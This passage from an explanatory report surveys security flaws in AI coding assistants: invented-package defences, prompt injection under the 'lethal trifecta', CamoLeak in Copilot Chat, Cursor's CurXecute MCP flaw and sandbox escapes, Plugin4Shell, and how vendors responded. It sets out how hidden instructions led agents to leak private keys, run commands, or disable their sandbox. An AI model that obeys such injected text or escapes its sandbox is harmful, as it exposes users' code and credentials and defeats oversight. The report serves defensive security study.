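| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, which tests whether generated code works, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell only about three points. Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama because it tended to classify every package as valid, including the ones it had invented.

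Retrieval looks less dependable in later work by Djire and colleagues, who tested seven defences on eight small open models in four languages. It lowered the rate of invented packages in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. They also checked whether the remaining suggestions suited the task, since a model can avoid inventing packages by recommending hardly any. By that standard, the best compromise was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, and which requires no retraining or outside data. When the researchers planted made-up package names in the prompts, rates rose by up to 45 percentage points, and retrieval and self-refinement did better than any method that only changes how the model picks tokens.

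*PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent all invented packages by monitoring the model while it writes. If such a system takes its list of real packages from a public registry, it will accept an attacker's package as soon as it is published there. Training methods that use the registry to label names as real or invented have the same weakness, because if an attacker registers an invented name before the labeling, it will be labeled real.

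Scanning a package's contents can fail too. The PhantomRaven packages on npm contained only a "Hello, world!" script. During installation, npm fetched the data-collecting code from the author's server, which many scanners did not check.

The remaining defense is to restrict which packages developers and agents may install. Spracklen recommends combining retrieval and fine-tuning with a curated list of known good packages, and some companies run an internal registry of vetted packages. Either way, somebody has to review each new package and keep the list current, which takes up time that coding assistants are supposed to save. Softjourn's rule, that a person checks every package an AI recommends, takes less work. It worked there because the malicious project was new and had few downloads, but a patient attacker can add convincing documentation and wait for the project to age.

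## Attacks through chat and agent features

Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both attacks depend on mixing trusted and untrusted text.

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection, but language models have no equally dependable defence against prompt injection. A vendor can label some text as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in it. This makes attacks fail more often, but the model still predicts each token from the whole context, including the untrusted text.

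Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of these attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can reword an instruction repeatedly. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds exceeds 50% at 14 versions and 90% at 45. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who has a copy of the tool can test versions privately and send the victim only one that works.

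### What an attacker needs

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through a tool that can access private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send information out. A stranger's bug report could trick the agent into sending off the order script's database password because the agent meets all three conditions. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Without access to the password, the agent can't leak it. If it reads only what the developer's own team has written, a stranger can't give it the instruction. If it can't send anything out, it may follow the instruction, but the password stays on the developer's computer.

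The first two are hard to give up, because an assistant has to read private code to explain it and has to read a stranger's proposed changes to review them. Vendors therefore usually block the routes by which data can leave, as Willison found in a long list of past cases. There are many such routes, including web requests, links that a user might click, and images. Images are especially troublesome because a browser loads them without a click, and the request for an image can carry data to the server that hosts it.

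Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from different companies through MCP, and no single vendor sees the whole setup. GitHub's official MCP server had all three properties by itself because it could read public bug reports, reach private repositories and publish changes.

### CamoLeak

Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the security firm Legit Security, found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat in June 2025. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. Copilot Chat reads pull requests to answer questions about a repository on GitHub's website. GitHub lets the author of a pull request include hidden comments, and Copilot read those as well. Copilot also works with the permissions of the person asking, so a stranger's hidden instruction could make it access the private repositories of any developer who asked about the pull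 request.

In his demonstrations, Mayraz extracted the description of an unfixed vulnerability from a private project. He also had Copilot search a victim's code for Amazon cloud keys and send him the result. A key stolen this way is more likely to work than one a model memorised in training, because it comes from files the victim is still using.

To prevent leaks through images, GitHub's site already blocked images from other companies' servers unless they passed through a GitHub service called Camo, which fetched only addresses that GitHub had approved in advance. Mayraz found a way to get data out using only approved addresses. GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat and told him on 14 August that the problem was solved. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes the fix more narrowly, as a block on using Camo to leak user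 information.

CamoLeak became public in October. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* lists a Register story from 9 October but names no author, so there is no basis for crediting the story to Claburn. The page's AI-written summary classes CamoLeak as an incident that caused harm, but the only thefts it mentions are proof-of-concept attacks, so "incident" overstates the known harm.

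Turning off images removed one way to leak data but left the other two conditions in place, because Copilot Chat still has to read pull requests and private code to be useful. Mayraz had also made it recommend a malicious package to another user, which doesn't require an image.

### Why the flaw came back

GitHub had fixed a similar leak in 2024. *GitHub Copilot Chat*, a post on the security blog Embrace the Red, showed that the Copilot Chat extension for the editor VS Code could leak data while it analysed untrusted code. The post advised GitHub to display no images or links, or only those from an approved list. Willison reported in his own *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub chose to block images from untrusted domains. He had already recorded the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

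A list of trusted domains is safe only if the services running on them are safe. GitHub trusted its own domain, which hosted a service that fetched images from other people's servers. The 2024 flaw was in an editor extension and CamoLeak was on the website, so GitHub probably didn't undo its earlier fix. In both products, it assumed it could let private data and strangers' text into the same context as long as it controlled where images came from. The 2025 fix is stricter, but it still depends on GitHub knowing every way data could leak.

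### When the tool can act

An attacker who controls a chat feature needs a way to get the data out, but one who controls an agent may not want data, because an agent that runs commands can delete files or install malware. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* points out that agents such as Cursor act with the permissions of the signed-in user. NVIDIA's researchers found that Cursor's safeguards blocked a malicious command in a bug report but didn't stop the agent from installing a malicious Python package from a pull request.

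Cursor's settings include a list of MCP servers, which are programs that Cursor starts. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, reports that Cursor ran any new entry on this list immediately, even when the agent had only suggested the edit and the developer had not yet accepted or rejected it. A stranger's message, arriving through a connected service such as Slack, could lead the agent to suggest such an edit. Abu's team at Aim Labs named the flaw CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135).

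Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. Abu says that version 1.3 contains the fix. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), gives 1.3.9, which is the safer version to assume. The record also describes the flaw differently, as Cursor asking for approval before editing an existing settings file but not before creating a new one.

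CurXecute has a severity score of 8.6 in its original record and 9.8 in the US National Vulnerability Database. The lower score is based on the attack being difficult and the attacker already having some access, while the higher one is based on neither. Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when it reviewed the flaw in August 2025. In October 2026, an automated forecast in the GCVE entry put the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at 1.8%.

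Cursor also fixed other flaws in this period. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reports that the security firm BackSlash had found four ways around the list of commands that Cursor was supposed to run only with permission. Another flaw, CVE-2025-54136, let an attacker take an MCP configuration the developer had already approved and replace it with a malicious one without any warning from Cursor.

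Later versions relied less on the developer's approval. Cursor 2 ran commands automatically inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit the damage they could do. Ravia (2026) explains in *DuneSlide* that this spares developers a stream of approval requests, which people tire of reading. His team at Cato AI Labs found two ways for a misled agent to escape the sandbox. The sandbox allowed a command to write to its working folder, but the agent could choose a folder outside the project (CVE-2026-50548). Cursor also checked whether links between files led outside the project, but when that check failed, it assumed they did not (CVE-2026-50549). Either flaw let the agent disable the sandbox and run later commands without restrictions.

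These are old kinds of mistakes. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) classes the folder flaw as path traversal, a familiar weakness in web servers. In ordinary software, a remote attacker usually can't choose which folder a command runs in. Prompt injection gave that choice to anyone whose text the agent might read.

Ravia reports a score of 9.8 for both flaws. MITRE's record for the folder flaw, published on 25 June 2026, lists a score of 9.3 on a newer version of the scale and no known exploitation at that time. Ravia's account followed on 1 July, about three months after Cursor had fixed both flaws in version 3.0. The fixes restore the sandbox but don't make the model better at recognising malicious instructions. That is a reasonable choice, since a working sandbox can contain an agent regardless of what misled it.

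### Plugin4Shell

Agents also run plugins, which add skills and tools and inherit the agent's permissions. Plugin marketplaces protect users by "pinning" each plugin to a reviewed version of its code and instructing the agent to install exactly that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked whether they received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report the approved version.

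The model plays no part in this attack, so prompt injection isn't needed. The attack more closely resembles Cursor's swapped MCP configuration, where an approval also stayed valid after the approved item was replaced. The remedy is a short check in the agent that compares the installed code with the pin.

AIR, a startup that sells protection for agent plugins, calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything at the time of the attack. The attacker still has to control the repository of a plugin the victim uses, for example by stealing its maintainer's account. AIR also concedes that a marketplace could block the main version of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects the repository set-up the attack requires. That wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which had a variant of the flaw. The finding is still embarrassing for the vendors, because four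 companies left out the same check in a feature whose only purpose was to guarantee which code would run.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) credits The Register's story on the flaw to Jessica Lyons, not Claburn. It also reports that, as of 21 September, Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed Codex in 0.146.0. Microsoft had no fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

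The vendors said little about the fixes. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that Anthropic's release notes for the corrected version mention connection drops and scrolling but not the flaw. OpenAI's changelog does mention the new check. The write-up gives no CVE number, and Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors, so companies that rely on advisories to decide when to update would have had none to consult.

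### Whose fault it is

Vendors don't accept every report as a flaw in their product. Cursor initially rejected Ravia's two reports, saying that its threat model, the list of attacks it tries to prevent, did not cover misuse of MCP servers. It reopened them three days later, after his team took them to Cursor's security staff. The initial rejection is hard to defend, because a sandbox exists to contain commands that go wrong and the agent could encounter the malicious text through an official integration or an ordinary web search.

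Anthropic had a better argument when it closed two reports about Claude Code as "Informative", according to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*. It compared the behaviour to a feature of git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, which also runs a helper program named in its settings. Phoenix Security accepts the comparison but argues that it counts against Anthropic, because git's feature has produced seven CVEs since 2020 and git's developers have added protections. Anthropic also confirmed that Claude Code deliberately skips asking whether to trust a folder when it runs without a person present. Nobody is there to answer during these automated runs, but they are also where an outsider's settings are most likely to get in.

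Google treated a comparable problem as a vulnerability. In April 2026 it patched a flaw that let an outsider's settings run commands through Gemini CLI before the sandbox started. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Google said it affected only automated runs. The two cases differ in detail, but they suggest that what counts as "intended behaviour" depends partly on company policy.

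Vendors disagree about how to treat the same class of flaw. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, compares how they responded to reports that coding agents could run a program planted in a malicious repository. GitHub accepted the report and paid a bounty, then lowered its severity rating to "low". OpenAI closed its report as "Not Applicable", and Google acknowledged the problem without promising a date. Amazon Web Services fixed its Kiro editor and published a CVE with a score of 8.8. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* says that most of the vendors the company contacted closed its reports without serious technical discussion. Both accounts come from companies with products to sell, and neither gives the vendors' reasoning in full.

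The argument for holding users responsible is that developers choose which repositories to open, and running code from a malicious one has always been dangerous. Researcher Ari Marzouk partly agrees. He found more than 30 flaws in over ten AI editors and assistants, and BeyondMachines reports that every product he tested was vulnerable. He blames vendors for ignoring risks in the editors their AI features are built on, but SC Media reports that he also advises developers to use the tools only with projects and MCP servers they trust. That advice is sensible, but it would not have stopped CamoLeak, because anyone can submit a pull request to a trusted project.

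Researchers presented attacks on AI coding agents at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, they ran their own code and stole credentials through agents in the three companies' own GitHub repositories. The companies shipped similar default configurations to customers. This makes it harder to blame users, since the companies can't reasonably expect every customer to configure the agents more safely than they did.

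Vendors also disagree with their own researchers about how closely users should have to supervise the model. Michael Stepankin of GitHub tested prompt injection against Copilot Chat in VS Code and found that even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, could be tricked reliably. The Stack reports that he concluded people still need to watch what the model does and confirm its actions. Cursor has since started running commands automatically by default, and Willison notes that Anthropic has done the same with Claude Code's auto mode on most of its paid plans. Fewer confirmations may well be an improvement if people were clicking through them unread, but a vendor that stops asking for approval can no longer argue that the user approved the risk.
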